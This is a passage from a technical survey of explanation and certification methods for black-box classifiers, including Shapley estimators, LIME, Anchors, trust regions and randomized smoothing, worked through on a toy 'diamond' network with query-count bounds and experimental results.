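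Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define the widely used interventional version. To calculate v(J), hold the features in J at the values they have in the input, draw the remaining features from background data, and average the network's scores. The Shapley value of feature j is then

φ_j = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

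where the sum runs over all subsets J that don't contain j, and d is the number of features. The second bracket is the change in the average score when feature j joins the subset. The first is a weight that gives every subset size the same total influence.

Musco and Witter (2024) note in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that the Shapley formula is the only one with four desirable properties. One of them, efficiency, means that the values add up to the difference between the network's score at the input and its average score on the background data.

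Suppose the background data for the diamond are uniform on the square from −1 to 1 in each feature. The absolute value of each feature then averages 0.5. The four subsets have the following values.

| Features held at (0.5, 0.2) | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| x1 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| x2 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Both | 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |

Adding x1 to the subset changes nothing, with or without x2, so its Shapley value is 0. Adding x2 raises the average by 0.3, with or without x1, so its Shapley value is 0.3. Yet raising either feature by 0.3 flips the label. A rejected applicant who sees a zero beside "income" could therefore wrongly conclude that a higher income would make no difference.

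The zero is correct for what a Shapley value measures, which is how much the feature's current value moves the score away from the background average. The input's x1 is 0.5, the same as the average size of x1 in the background data, so it moves the score neither up nor down. The Shapley value doesn't measure what would happen if x1 changed, or how far away the boundary is. Researchers disagree about whether a method that gives such a feature a zero is defective, and later comparisons with formal definitions of relevance address this dispute.

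### Choosing the baseline

Shapley values depend on what the input is compared with. Some implementations use a single baseline input instead of background data. With the baseline (0, 0), the centre of the diamond, the values are −0.5 for x1 and −0.2 for x2. With the baseline (1, 1), they are 0.5 and 0.8. Changing the baseline reverses the sign of both values, although the network, the input and the boundary stay the same.

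Integrated gradients, a related method, also needs a baseline. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each component of that average by the input's value minus the baseline's value for that feature. On the diamond, the results match the Shapley values for these two baselines.

In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) review earlier comparisons in which using black images, random noise and blurred images as baselines led to very different explanations. They argue that a baseline is meant to be neutral, and that the neutral inputs are those on the decision boundary, where the network scores the competing labels equally. Their method samples the boundary and picks one point on it as the baseline for each input.

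Using a boundary point as the baseline makes the scores easier to connect with the boundary. For (0.5, 0.2), the nearest boundary point is (0.65, 0.35), which gives each feature a score of 0.15, the amount both must increase to reach the boundary by the shortest route. But using the boundary point (0.8, 0.2) gives x1 a score of 0.3 and x2 a score of 0, so the examiner still has to choose a point and report it. Morasso and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data.

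### KernelSHAP and the cost of exact values

The Shapley formula uses the value of every subset of features, and d features have 2^d subsets. That is four for the diamond, about a billion for 30 features, and about 10^236 for an image of 784 pixels. Shortcuts exist for some kinds of model, such as decision trees, but for a general neural network the Shapley values have to be estimated from a sample of subsets.

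Research on this problem counts evaluations of v, but one evaluation can take many queries to the network. If v(J) is an average over 100 background inputs, each evaluation takes 100 queries, so 1,000 evaluations take 100,000. A method that uses a single baseline needs only one query per evaluation. The inputs that the network receives are mixtures of real ones and may be unlike anything in the training data, which a dishonest owner can exploit to manipulate the scores.

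KernelSHAP, the most widely used estimator, treats the problem as a regression. It looks for scores φ_1, ..., φ_d such that the scores of the features in any subset J add up to roughly v(J) − v(∅), and it requires the total over all features to be exactly right. The squared error for a subset of size s has the weight

w(s) = 1 / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. If the regression includes every subset, its solution is exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP solves it for a random sample of subsets instead. On the diamond, the two subsets with one feature each give the equations φ_1 = 0 and φ_2 = 0.3, which are already the answer.

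KernelSHAP draws subsets with probability proportional to w(s), so it favours very small and very large ones. With 100 features, it draws subsets of size 1 about 25 times as often as subsets of size 50. Musco and Witter describe this choice as a heuristic and replace it with leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each row of a regression can affect the solution. Calculating these scores normally requires the whole table of 2^d rows, but they prove that here the leverage score of a subset of size s is 1/C(d, s). Sampling therefore only requires picking a size at random, with all sizes equally likely, and then picking a random subset of that size.

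They call the resulting method Leverage SHAP and prove a bound on its error. With a number of evaluations that grows in proportion to d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ), the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

‖φ − φ̃‖² ≤ ε γ ‖φ‖²

Here φ̃ is the estimate. In an additive model, each feature contributes a fixed amount, and γ measures how badly such a model fits the values of the subsets. For the diamond, γ is zero because the two features contribute separately. Networks in which features interact strongly have a larger γ and need more evaluations for the same accuracy. For a given accuracy and γ, doubling the number of features slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations. This growth is much slower than the exponential growth in the bounds for copying a curved boundary from counterfactuals.

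KernelSHAP had no such guarantee until Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) gave one in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*. KernelSHAP's bound is larger than Leverage SHAP's by a factor of about log d in the worst case, but smaller by a factor of d/log d for some models. No sampling scheme was best in all of their experiments either.

Musco and Witter measured the error of three estimators, using ten evaluations per feature. For three of their eight datasets, the table shows the mean squared error divided by the squared length of the true Shapley value vector.

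| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| NHANES | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

An error of 0.014 means the estimate is off by about 12% of the length of the true vector, and an error of 0.118 means about 34%. The true values in this test came from tree models, for which exact calculation is fast. Chen and colleagues also used tree models when they tested inputs of up to 3,072 features, the number in a CIFAR-10 image. Nobody can calculate the exact values for a general neural network of that size, so γ, and therefore the error, could be quite different for such a network.

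### Why sampling in pairs works

Much of the advantage of the SHAP library's version of KernelSHAP comes from paired sampling. Whenever it draws a subset of features, it also evaluates the subset containing all the other features. In Musco and Witter's tests, pairing reduced the error of Leverage SHAP by a factor of about four or more.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Any v is the sum of an even part, which has the same value for a subset and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite values for the two. The even part contributes nothing to the Shapley values. Let j be a feature, J a subset without j, and K the subset of all the remaining features. The complement of J is K with j added, and the complement of K is J with j added. In the even part, adding j to J and adding j to K therefore change the value by opposite amounts.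 These changes have equal weights in the Shapley formula, so they cancel. Evaluating each subset together with its complement separates the odd part from the even part, which would otherwise act as noise.

Their estimator, OddSHAP, models only the odd part. It first fits decision trees to the sampled values to find the most important interactions, then runs a regression on those interactions. With about 11,000 evaluations on a crime dataset with 101 features, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for Leverage SHAP.

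### Surrogates for the subset values

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) introduces Regression MSR, which also begins with a surrogate. The method fits a model v̂, such as a set of decision trees, to sampled values of v and calculates the exact Shapley values of v̂. It then corrects them by adding sample-based estimates of the Shapley values of v − v̂. If the fit and the correction use separate samples, the result is unbiased, and the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of features. The error was up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and up to 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. With few evaluations, however, the tree version did worse than KernelSHAP because there was too little data to fit the trees well.

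Fumagalli and colleagues point out that without the correction, estimates from a surrogate of the wrong form may never converge to the true Shapley values, however many evaluations are used. On the crime data, the mean squared error was 5.3 for an uncorrected surrogate and 0.56 for Regression MSR.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared 11 estimators, and OddSHAP had the best average rank. Regression MSR was slightly more accurate than OddSHAP on both neural networks in the comparison, a language model with 14 features and an image model with 16. The differences are small, and two networks are too few to show which method is generally more accurate on neural networks.

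### Choosing subsets adaptively

All the estimators above fix their sampling method before any subset is evaluated. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead uses earlier results to choose each new subset. It models v with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty range with each prediction, and evaluates the subset expected to most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. This requires fewer evaluations, but refitting the Gaussian process after each one can take hours.

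In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) made the approach 233 to 1,634 times faster with about the same accuracy. They model only the odd part of v, choose subsets in complementary pairs, and refit the model only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. They tested it on 15 explanation problems with 13 to 111 players (features or groups of features), using up to 8,192 evaluations. Averaged over the problems, ShapleyOG's error was the lowest at every budget from 256 evaluations up, and it sometimes matched OddSHAP's accuracy with about half as many evaluations.

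Whether this saves time depends on how long the network takes per evaluation. With 8,192 evaluations and many players, ShapleyOG's own calculations take about 15 minutes. If each evaluation takes 0.1 seconds, the evaluations add another 14 minutes, and in this range ShapleyOG was more accurate than its competitors for the same total time. If each evaluation takes 0.01 seconds, OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner.

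Rundel and colleagues also ran the method with 1,024 players. Their calculation of one essential quantity took 14 seconds, while the older calculation had not finished after 24 hours. However, the image and language networks in their main test had only 14 to 16 players, and non-adaptive estimators did better on some of the smaller problems, for reasons that are still unclear.

### Errors that more queries remove, and errors that they don't

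Two runs of LIME on the same input draw different samples and return different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this source of uncertainty. It is also the easiest source to reduce. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for a linear model, the gap between LIME's coefficients and their long-run values shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so quadrupling n halves the gap.

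On the diamond, with a square of half-width 0.5, the fitted slope for x2 is typically within about 0.05 of −0.57 after 100 queries, and within about 0.005 after 10,000. The true slope is −1. More queries make the fitted slope more repeatable, but they don't remove the error of 0.43 that comes from fitting one straight line across a bend. The surrogate's score at the input likewise converges to 0.21 instead of 0.3. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that binned LIME generally has a persistent error of this kind at the input even when the model is linear.

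BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which Hill and colleagues use for comparison, replace the ordinary linear regression with a Bayesian one and report an interval with each score. The interval shows how much the coefficient might change with more samples from the same neighbourhood. On the diamond, more samples would narrow the interval around −0.57 until it excluded the true slope. A narrow interval is therefore evidence that the user has made enough queries, but not that the slope is right.

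Shapley estimates have a second sampling error, from the background data. The diamond's value for x1 is the average of |x1| in the background minus 0.5. With 100 background inputs, that average is typically off by about 0.03, even if the method evaluates all four subsets exactly. A larger background sample reduces this error but requires more queries per evaluation. Choosing a different background distribution, by contrast, changes the quantity that the method estimates.

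### Uncertainty from the shape of the boundary

Even explanations without sampling error can differ sharply between neighbouring inputs, as the diamond's gradients do on either side of x2 = 0. Hill and colleagues designed GPEC to warn users about this. It treats an explanation method as an unknown function from inputs to feature scores and models that function with a Gaussian process. For each input, GPEC reports the variance of the Gaussian process's prediction as the uncertainty. This variance combines sampling error with a component that depends on the decision boundary.

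The second component comes from how GPEC measures the similarity between two inputs. It samples points on the boundary, using DeepDIG for neural networks, and estimates the distance between each pair along the boundary. On the diamond, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1) are 0.2 apart in a straight line but 0.28 apart along the boundary, because the boundary turns a corner at (1, 0). The similarity of two boundary points is exp(−λD), where D is the distance along the boundary and λ is a setting. For two ordinary inputs, GPEC averages the similarities of boundary points, giving the most weight to those near each input. Where the boundary is crooked, neighbouring inputs count as less similar, so the explanation of one is weaker evidence about the other and the uncertainty rises.

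Hill and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty falls when stronger regularisation, a training penalty on complexity, makes a model simpler. For tree models on a credit dataset, GPEC's average uncertainty fell from 2.67 to 0.25, while BayesSHAP's barely moved, from 0.019 to 0.018. For a neural network trained on MNIST, the figures for GPEC, BayesSHAP and BayesLIME all fell by about two thirds. On CIFAR-10, GPEC's figure barely changed, from 0.029 to 0.028. The evidence that GPEC detects something the Bayesian intervals miss is therefore stronger for tree models than for networks. The test also assumes that regularisation simplifies the boundary, and it measures complexity rather than how often explanations mislead.

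GPEC does most of its computation in advance. Once trained, it took 13 seconds to produce uncertainties for 100 MNIST images, compared with nearly 12 hours for BayesSHAP. Its results depend on how well the sampled points represent the decision boundary, and accurate sampling takes time. A high uncertainty indicates that explanations may change nearby, but it doesn't give the region in which a particular explanation holds.

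## Claims about a whole region, checked by sampling

If an explanation is meant to hold across a region of inputs, anyone who can query the network can check it by sampling inputs from that region and counting how often the explanation is wrong. Some methods also search for the region and report the largest one that passes such a check. Estimating how often an explanation fails takes few queries, but finding a rare failure can take more queries than anyone could make.

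### Fidelity, precision and coverage

Fidelity measures how closely an explanation's predictions match the network's over a stated region. Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, define it as the share of inputs in the region that the surrogate and the network label the same way. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, instead define fidelity at each input as 1 minus the absolute difference between the explanation's score and the network's, and look for the lowest value in the region.

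The two definitions can give different results. In the diamond network, where f = 1 − |x1| − |x2|, the gradient at (0.5, 0.2) gives the surrogate 1 − x1 − x2. The box within 0.25 of this input on each axis extends to x2 = −0.05, just past the bend at x2 = 0. At that edge, the surrogate's score is 0.1 too high. The labels still agree everywhere in the box, so fidelity is 100% by the first definition, but the lowest fidelity by the second is 0.9.

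A rule pairs a set of conditions with a label, and is usually measured by its precision and coverage. Precision is the share of inputs meeting the conditions that the network gives that label, and coverage is the share of all inputs that meet the conditions. Suppose the rule is that every input in the box above is positive, and inputs are uniform on the square from −1 to 1. The box fills 6.25% of the square, so the rule's coverage is 6.25%. The points in the box that the network labels negative form a triangle at the corner (0.75, 0.45), with two sides of length 0.2. The triangle's area is 0.02 and the box's is 0.25, so the rule is wrong on 8% of the box and its precision is 92%.

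Narrowing the region often improves fidelity. CLIME, a tool by Shrotri and colleagues, lets a user define the region with logical constraints. They used it to explain random forests that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For men without a college degree, the linear surrogates had an average fidelity of 0.68. When they also required that capital gains and losses be unknown, the average fidelity rose to 0.98.

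High fidelity is of little use if the region contains the wrong kind of input. Shrotri and colleagues tested a classifier designed to deceive explainers, which uses race to decide on realistic inputs and an irrelevant feature on unrealistic ones. LIME's samples were mostly unrealistic, and all 200 of its explanations ranked the irrelevant feature first. Measuring LIME's fidelity more accurately on those samples would not have exposed the bias. CLIME sampled only inputs that differed in at most two features from each of three similar real examples, and 60% of its explanations ranked race first.

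### Estimating a share and finding a violation

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent queries that are enough to estimate a share to within t, with probability at least 1 − δ:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For t = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 738 queries. This number doesn't depend on the number of features or the size of the network, so it is enough for an image classifier as well as for the diamond. Halving t quadruples the number of queries. The calculation assumes that the examiner can draw inputs at will, which outside auditors often cannot do.

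Finding a single violation in the box takes far fewer queries. Each query misses the triangle with probability 0.92, and 0.92^36 is just under 0.05, so 36 queries find a negative point with 95% probability.

This advantage disappears as the number of features grows. Suppose the side of the box stays at 0.5 and the violating points are those whose distances from the corner, measured along each axis, add up to less than 0.2. With two features, these points form the same triangle as before. With d features, they fill a fraction 0.4^d / d! of the box.

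| Features | Violating share of the box | Queries to find a violation with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 36 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 280 |
| 5 | 0.0085% | 35,000 |
| 10 | 3 in 10^11 | 10^11 |

At a thousand queries a second, 10^11 queries take more than three years. An examiner who finds no violation in 738 queries can report with 95% confidence that less than about 0.4% of the box violates the rule, but cannot conclude that the rule has no exceptions.

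Uniform sampling is an especially poor way to find this corner. If the network is linear in the box and returns scores, 11 queries are enough to calculate all ten slopes, and a twelfth, at the corner where those slopes predict the lowest score, finds the violation. This method is unreliable for a network with many bends, because the slopes at the centre may point away from the violating part of the box.

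### How Anchors builds a rule

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision is at least a chosen level τ, normally 95%. Each condition in the rule holds a feature at its value in the input, or within the same bin. The other features vary according to a distribution that the user supplies. For tabular data, *Anchors* draws their values from a validation dataset. For text, it substitutes similar words, and for images, it covers the free parts with another picture.

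The basic method has four steps:

1. Start with an empty rule, which covers every input.
2. Form candidate rules by adding one more condition that the input satisfies.
3. Sample inputs that satisfy each candidate, query the network, and keep the candidate with the highest estimated precision.
4. Stop if its precision is at least τ with high confidence. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

For the diamond, we divide each feature's range from −1 to 1 into four equal bins. The input (0.5, 0.2) falls in the bin from 0 to 0.5 for both features. The diamond fills half the square, so the empty rule has a precision of 50%. Requiring either x1 or x2 alone to be in its bin raises the precision to 75%. This is not enough, so the method requires both, which gives a precision of 100% and a coverage of 6.25%. The combined rule fails only at the corner (0.5, 0.5), which lies on the boundary and gets the negative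 label, but sampling has zero probability of drawing that single point.

### How the bandit procedure allots queries

Giving every candidate the same number of queries in step 3 would waste most of them on rules clearly worse than the best. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines. They use an existing procedure, KL-LUCB, which keeps upper and lower confidence bounds on each candidate's precision.

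In each round, KL-LUCB picks the candidate with the highest estimated precision and, among the rest, the one with the highest upper bound. It draws one sample for each and updates their bounds. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound is no more than ε above the first's lower bound. With the paper's settings, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the chosen rule's precision is within 0.1 of the best candidate's with probability at least 95%.

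The tolerance ε is necessary because no number of queries would separate tied candidates, such as the two one-condition rules for the diamond. An earlier version of the method, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), made the same comparisons with Hoeffding bounds. The bounds in KL-LUCB are tighter for precisions near 0% or 100%, and good rules have precisions near 100%.

The best candidate may still fall short of τ, so the method keeps sampling it until the lower bound on its precision is above τ or the upper bound is below τ. The number of samples needed depends on how close the true precision is to τ. Suppose τ is 0.95. If a rule has no exceptions, 59 samples are enough to put a 95% lower bound above τ, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If the true precision is 96%, it takes about 2,700 samples, and somewhat more once the bounds allow for repeated checking. At exactly 95%, the sampling might never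 end, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest setting a maximum.

A method that keeps only one rule at a time cannot undo a bad choice. The full version of Anchors therefore keeps the ten best candidates at each stage and returns the qualifying rule with the greatest coverage. *A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of Anchors for text, notes that the default implementation looks for the shortest rule instead, because coverage can take a lot of computation to measure and shorter rules tend to cover more.

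### How well the rules worked

Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors on three tabular datasets. The results below are for a network with two layers of 50 units. The LIME column shows how often a user would be right if they applied LIME's linear model for one input to every test input.

| Dataset | Precision of Anchors | Precision of LIME | Coverage of Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% |
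| Reoffending | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% |
| Loans | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% |

The reoffending rules missed the 95% target. This can happen because the guarantee applies to the distribution the method samples from, and the test used new data. On average, a rule applied to 1.1% of people.

In one study, 26 students predicted what a model would do on new inputs, or answered "I don't know". After seeing one explanation of an income prediction, students given a rule were right every time they made a prediction, compared with 68% of the time for those given LIME. But the students given a rule made predictions for only 43% of inputs, compared with 89% for those given LIME. On the reoffending data, however, precision was as high after one LIME explanation as after one rule, and after two explanations of income predictions, it was slightly higher with LIME.

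Rules become long near the decision boundary. In one income example, the model gave the predicted label a probability of only 0.57, and the rule needed nine of the person's twelve features. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a linear explanation may be more informative in such cases, since a rule that long shows little except that the boundary is close.

### How many queries short rules need

Anchors controls the precision of its rules but doesn't guarantee that they are short. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, show that its rules can be much longer than necessary. Suppose a classifier has d binary features and returns the positive label when exactly one of two particular features is on. A rule that fixes both of these features has no exceptions. But fixing only one of them leaves the label as unpredictable as before, so every one-condition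 rule has a precision of 50%, whether or not its feature is relevant. Anchors therefore has no basis for choosing a relevant feature, and may add all d − 2 irrelevant ones before it has both relevant ones. Keeping several candidate rules doesn't solve the problem, because similar classifiers make that version fail too.

Blanc and colleagues instead choose features using noise sensitivity, the probability that the label changes when each feature is redrawn at random with a small probability p. They fix the feature that reduces noise sensitivity most on average. In the example, with p = 0.1, the noise sensitivity is 0.095. Fixing a relevant feature lowers it to 0.05, while fixing an irrelevant one leaves it unchanged, so the method finds a relevant feature immediately.

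For all but a share δ of inputs, this method provably returns a rule with at most a share ε of exceptions. The rule's length is polynomial in C, 1/ε and 1/δ, where C is the average length of the shortest exception-free rule. The number of queries is polynomial in these quantities and the number of features d. The bound on length doesn't depend on d, so adding irrelevant features doesn't make it worse.

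The result shows that the number of queries doesn't have to grow exponentially, but it doesn't give a practical bound on that number. Working through the proof gives a bound on the rule's length proportional to C^6 / ((εδ)^27 ε^3). With ε and δ both at 0.1, the bound includes a factor of 10^57, far more than the number of features in any dataset. The method may do much better in practice, but the paper contains no experiments. The proof also assumes binary features and uniformly distributed inputs. *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals* (2022) draws on a query-efficient way to find short rules for monotone models, in which raising a feature never changes the label from positive to negative.

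Allowing a few exceptions keeps the number of queries down. To confirm by queries alone that a rule has no exceptions, an examiner has to try every combination of the features the rule leaves free. With 30 binary features, two of them fixed, that takes 2^28, or about 268 million, queries. Exception-free rules can also be much longer. Blanc and colleagues note that a classifier can have a one-feature rule with 1% exceptions even though the only rule without exceptions fixes every feature. The features fixed by an exception-free rule are called a sufficient subset, and a verifier may be able to prove from the weights that they are sufficient.

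### Searching for a trust region

A user who has an explanation may want to know how far from the input it holds. Dhurandhar and colleagues designed Ecertify to find the largest box around the input in which the explanation's fidelity never falls below a threshold θ. They call this box a trust region. Their method works with any explanation that gives a prediction for other inputs, and it needs only queries to the network.

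For the diamond, take the surrogate 1 − x1 − x2 and a threshold of 0.75. Where x2 is negative, the surrogate's score is too high by 2|x2|, which reaches 0.25 at x2 = −0.125. The largest valid box therefore has a half-width of 0.325. It includes some points with a negative label but is still valid because the surrogate predicts their scores correctly.

Ecertify searches over box sizes. If it finds no violation in a box, it tries one up to twice as large and samples only the part it has not yet checked. Suppose it has accepted half-widths of 0.1 and 0.2 on the diamond and now tries 0.4. One eighth of the newly added area has a fidelity below 0.75, so a few dozen queries will almost certainly find a violation. Ecertify then measures how far the violating point is from the input along each axis. The smallest of these distances that exceeds the last accepted half-width becomes an upper bound on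 the answer, and the next half-width it tries is halfway between the two.

The ceiling can be too low. If the violating point is (0.75, −0.2), the distances are 0.25 in x1 and 0.4 in x2, so the ceiling is 0.25. The violation is entirely due to x2, but the ceiling set by x1 prevents the search from reaching the correct answer of 0.325.

Ecertify can choose its samples in three ways:

- **Uniform:** It draws all Q queries uniformly from the new part of the box.
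- **Uniform incremental:** It draws a few random centres and samples around each, then repeats this with more centres and fewer samples per centre.
- **Adaptive incremental:** It also starts from random centres, but repeatedly discards the half with the highest fidelity and concentrates its queries around the rest.

### A bound with an unknown term

For uniform sampling, Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that the lowest fidelity in the sample is within ε of the true minimum with probability at least

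1 − exp(−QF)

F is the share of the sampled region where the fidelity is within ε of the true minimum. On the diamond, with a half-width of 0.4, the true minimum is 0.6. If ε is 0.15, F is one eighth, the share of the new area where the fidelity is at most 0.75. Ten queries then give a bound of 71%, and 100 queries give a bound above 99.99%. With ten features and an ε that just covers the violating corner, F would be about 3 in 10^11, and 10,000 queries would give a bound of 0.00003%.

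The examiner doesn't know F, because it depends on the part of the region that the search is meant to find. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled fidelities, using either the lowest sampled value or the threshold θ in place of the true minimum. This estimate is circular in the case that matters most, when every sample has missed a rare corner, because the sample then contains no information about how large that corner is.

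Their synthetic test shows how large the error can be. The network's score near the input is the sum of d features, and the explanation gives each feature a slope of 0.75 when the true slope is 1. The explanation's error is largest at two opposite corners of the box, and the correct half-width is 1/d. With ten features and 1,000 or more uniform queries per box, the estimated bound was 1.000 for ε = 0.01. Yet in the correct box, only about 6 in 10^14 points have a fidelity within 0.01 of the minimum, so the true bound is close to zero. The uniform incremental method also had an estimated bound of 1.000, but with 10,000 queries it returned an average half-width of 0.117 instead of the correct 0.1. In a box of that size, the fidelity falls to 0.71.

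### Experiments with trust regions

Most of the half-widths in the synthetic test were nevertheless close to correct. With 10,000 features and 10,000 queries per box, the three strategies returned half-widths between 0.000089 and 0.000094, against a correct value of 0.0001. Uniform sampling took 5 seconds, the adaptive method took 88 seconds, and an optimisation toolbox that the researchers adapted for comparison took 4,385 seconds.

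This accuracy may owe more to the ceiling than to the sampling. If the first violating point comes from a box of half-width 1, the smallest of its d coordinate distances from the center averages about 1/(d + 1), which is very close to the correct half-width in this test, 1/d. When Dhurandhar and colleagues set the ceiling to the mean or the largest distance instead, the method overestimated the half-width in high dimensions. A test with a correct half-width other than 1/d would be more informative.

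They also tested Ecertify on LIME and SHAP explanations of real models. For ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, the boxes' half-widths were around 0.00001 or less. Even if pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring brightness levels are about 0.004 apart, so a box that small contains no other ordinary digital image. This is mainly evidence that these explanations don't generalise beyond the image they explain.

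The regions were wider on HELOC, a credit dataset with 23 features. LIME's regions there were usually larger than SHAP's, but its fidelity at the input itself was sometimes lower, and in one case it was below the threshold. Explanations for other applicants inside a region shared 85% of their top five features with the original explanation, compared with 77% for applicants outside it.

Reusing explanations within their regions saved about 80% of the queries that LIME would have made for the whole dataset. However, the researchers counted an applicant as covered as long as at least the top 60% of their features were inside the box. When they required 80%, the boxes covered almost no one else. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to most of the reused explanations, although their measured fidelity was usually above the threshold.

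### Randomized smoothing

A few thousand queries can support a claim about every point in a region if the examiner changes the classifier. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) use the original classifier to label many copies of an input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and return the most common label. This procedure is itself a classifier, called the smoothed classifier. It needs only the original classifier's labels, so it works with a network of any size or design.

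Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's label is then constant at every point less than R from the input, where

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With two labels, the formula simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these two probabilities alone.

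The guarantee is possible because the noise limits how fast the probabilities can change. Moving the input a short distance only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the share with each label cannot change abruptly. The review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives the exact limit: Φ⁻¹ of a label's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the original network is. The examiner sets this limit by choosing σ, whereas finding the limit on the diamond network's slope required its weights.

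For the diamond at (0.5, 0.2), with σ = 0.1, about 98.3% of noisy copies are positive, so the radius is 0.1 × 2.12, or 0.21. This matches the distance to the original boundary because the boundary is almost flat at this scale, and smoothing doesn't move a flat boundary. With σ = 0.6, only about 45% of noisy copies are positive, so the smoothed classifier labels this input negative, while the original labels it positive. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier.

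A bank that wants to rely on the certificate therefore has to make its decisions with the smoothed classifier, which takes many queries per decision. Dhurandhar and colleagues knew of no method that certifies the robustness of the original network from queries alone.

### Queries for a smoothing certificate

The examiner has to estimate p_A from samples and use a lower confidence bound in the formula, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. On the diamond with σ = 0.1, using a 99.9% confidence bound from 1,000 queries would typically reduce the certified radius from 0.21 to about 0.18.

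Large radii take many more queries. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies have the same label, the lower bound on p_A is 0.9931, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. With 10,000 queries the maximum is 3.20σ, and with 100,000 it is 3.81σ. Increasing σ extends the radius without more queries, but makes the original network less accurate on the noisy copies.

*LipNeXt* (2026) reports that a certificate usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of queries per image, with a false-certificate rate below 0.1%. That rate doesn't depend on how rare the original network's violations are, which is the main advantage over searching for them at random.

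Cohen and colleagues certified classifiers for full-size ImageNet photographs, which other certification methods of the time couldn't do. The table shows the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
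| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 allows one pixel value to change by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixel values to change by 8 levels each. The certificates therefore cover small disturbances but not changes such as rotating an object.

### Where smoothing stands now

Smoothing is still among the best methods for certifying robustness to changes measured in straight-line distance. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names it and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches. Lipschitz networks limit by design how much their scores can change for a given change in the input, so one query gives a certificate that holds with certainty. *LipNeXt* extends them to models with billions of parameters, which weakens the older argument that only smoothing works at large scale.

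*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares certificates from smoothing with certificates from a built-in Lipschitz limit, on the same network, which labels every pixel of an image. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to give better certificates than the built-in limit, and took about 2,000 times as long. However, developers have to build the limit in before training, so smoothing is often the only one of the two available for a network that already exists.

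Other researchers are trying to reduce the number of samples. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the input, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. On CIFAR-10, with uniform noise and changes of up to 1.0 in total across all pixels, its certified accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 59.4% for an earlier method. The calculation uses the network's internals, so someone who sees only labels can no longer use this method. The linear approximation must also hold across the range of the noise, which is least likely for inputs near bends in the network.

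## How many queries an outside auditor needs

In most of the checks so far, the examiner runs the explanation method and trusts the answers. But a rejected loan applicant gets both the decision and the explanation from the lender, who has a reason to make the decision look fair. Outsiders may want to pool many decisions to check whether the explanations are true. The number of decisions they need depends mainly on how large a region each explanation covers.

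### Explanations that hide a bias

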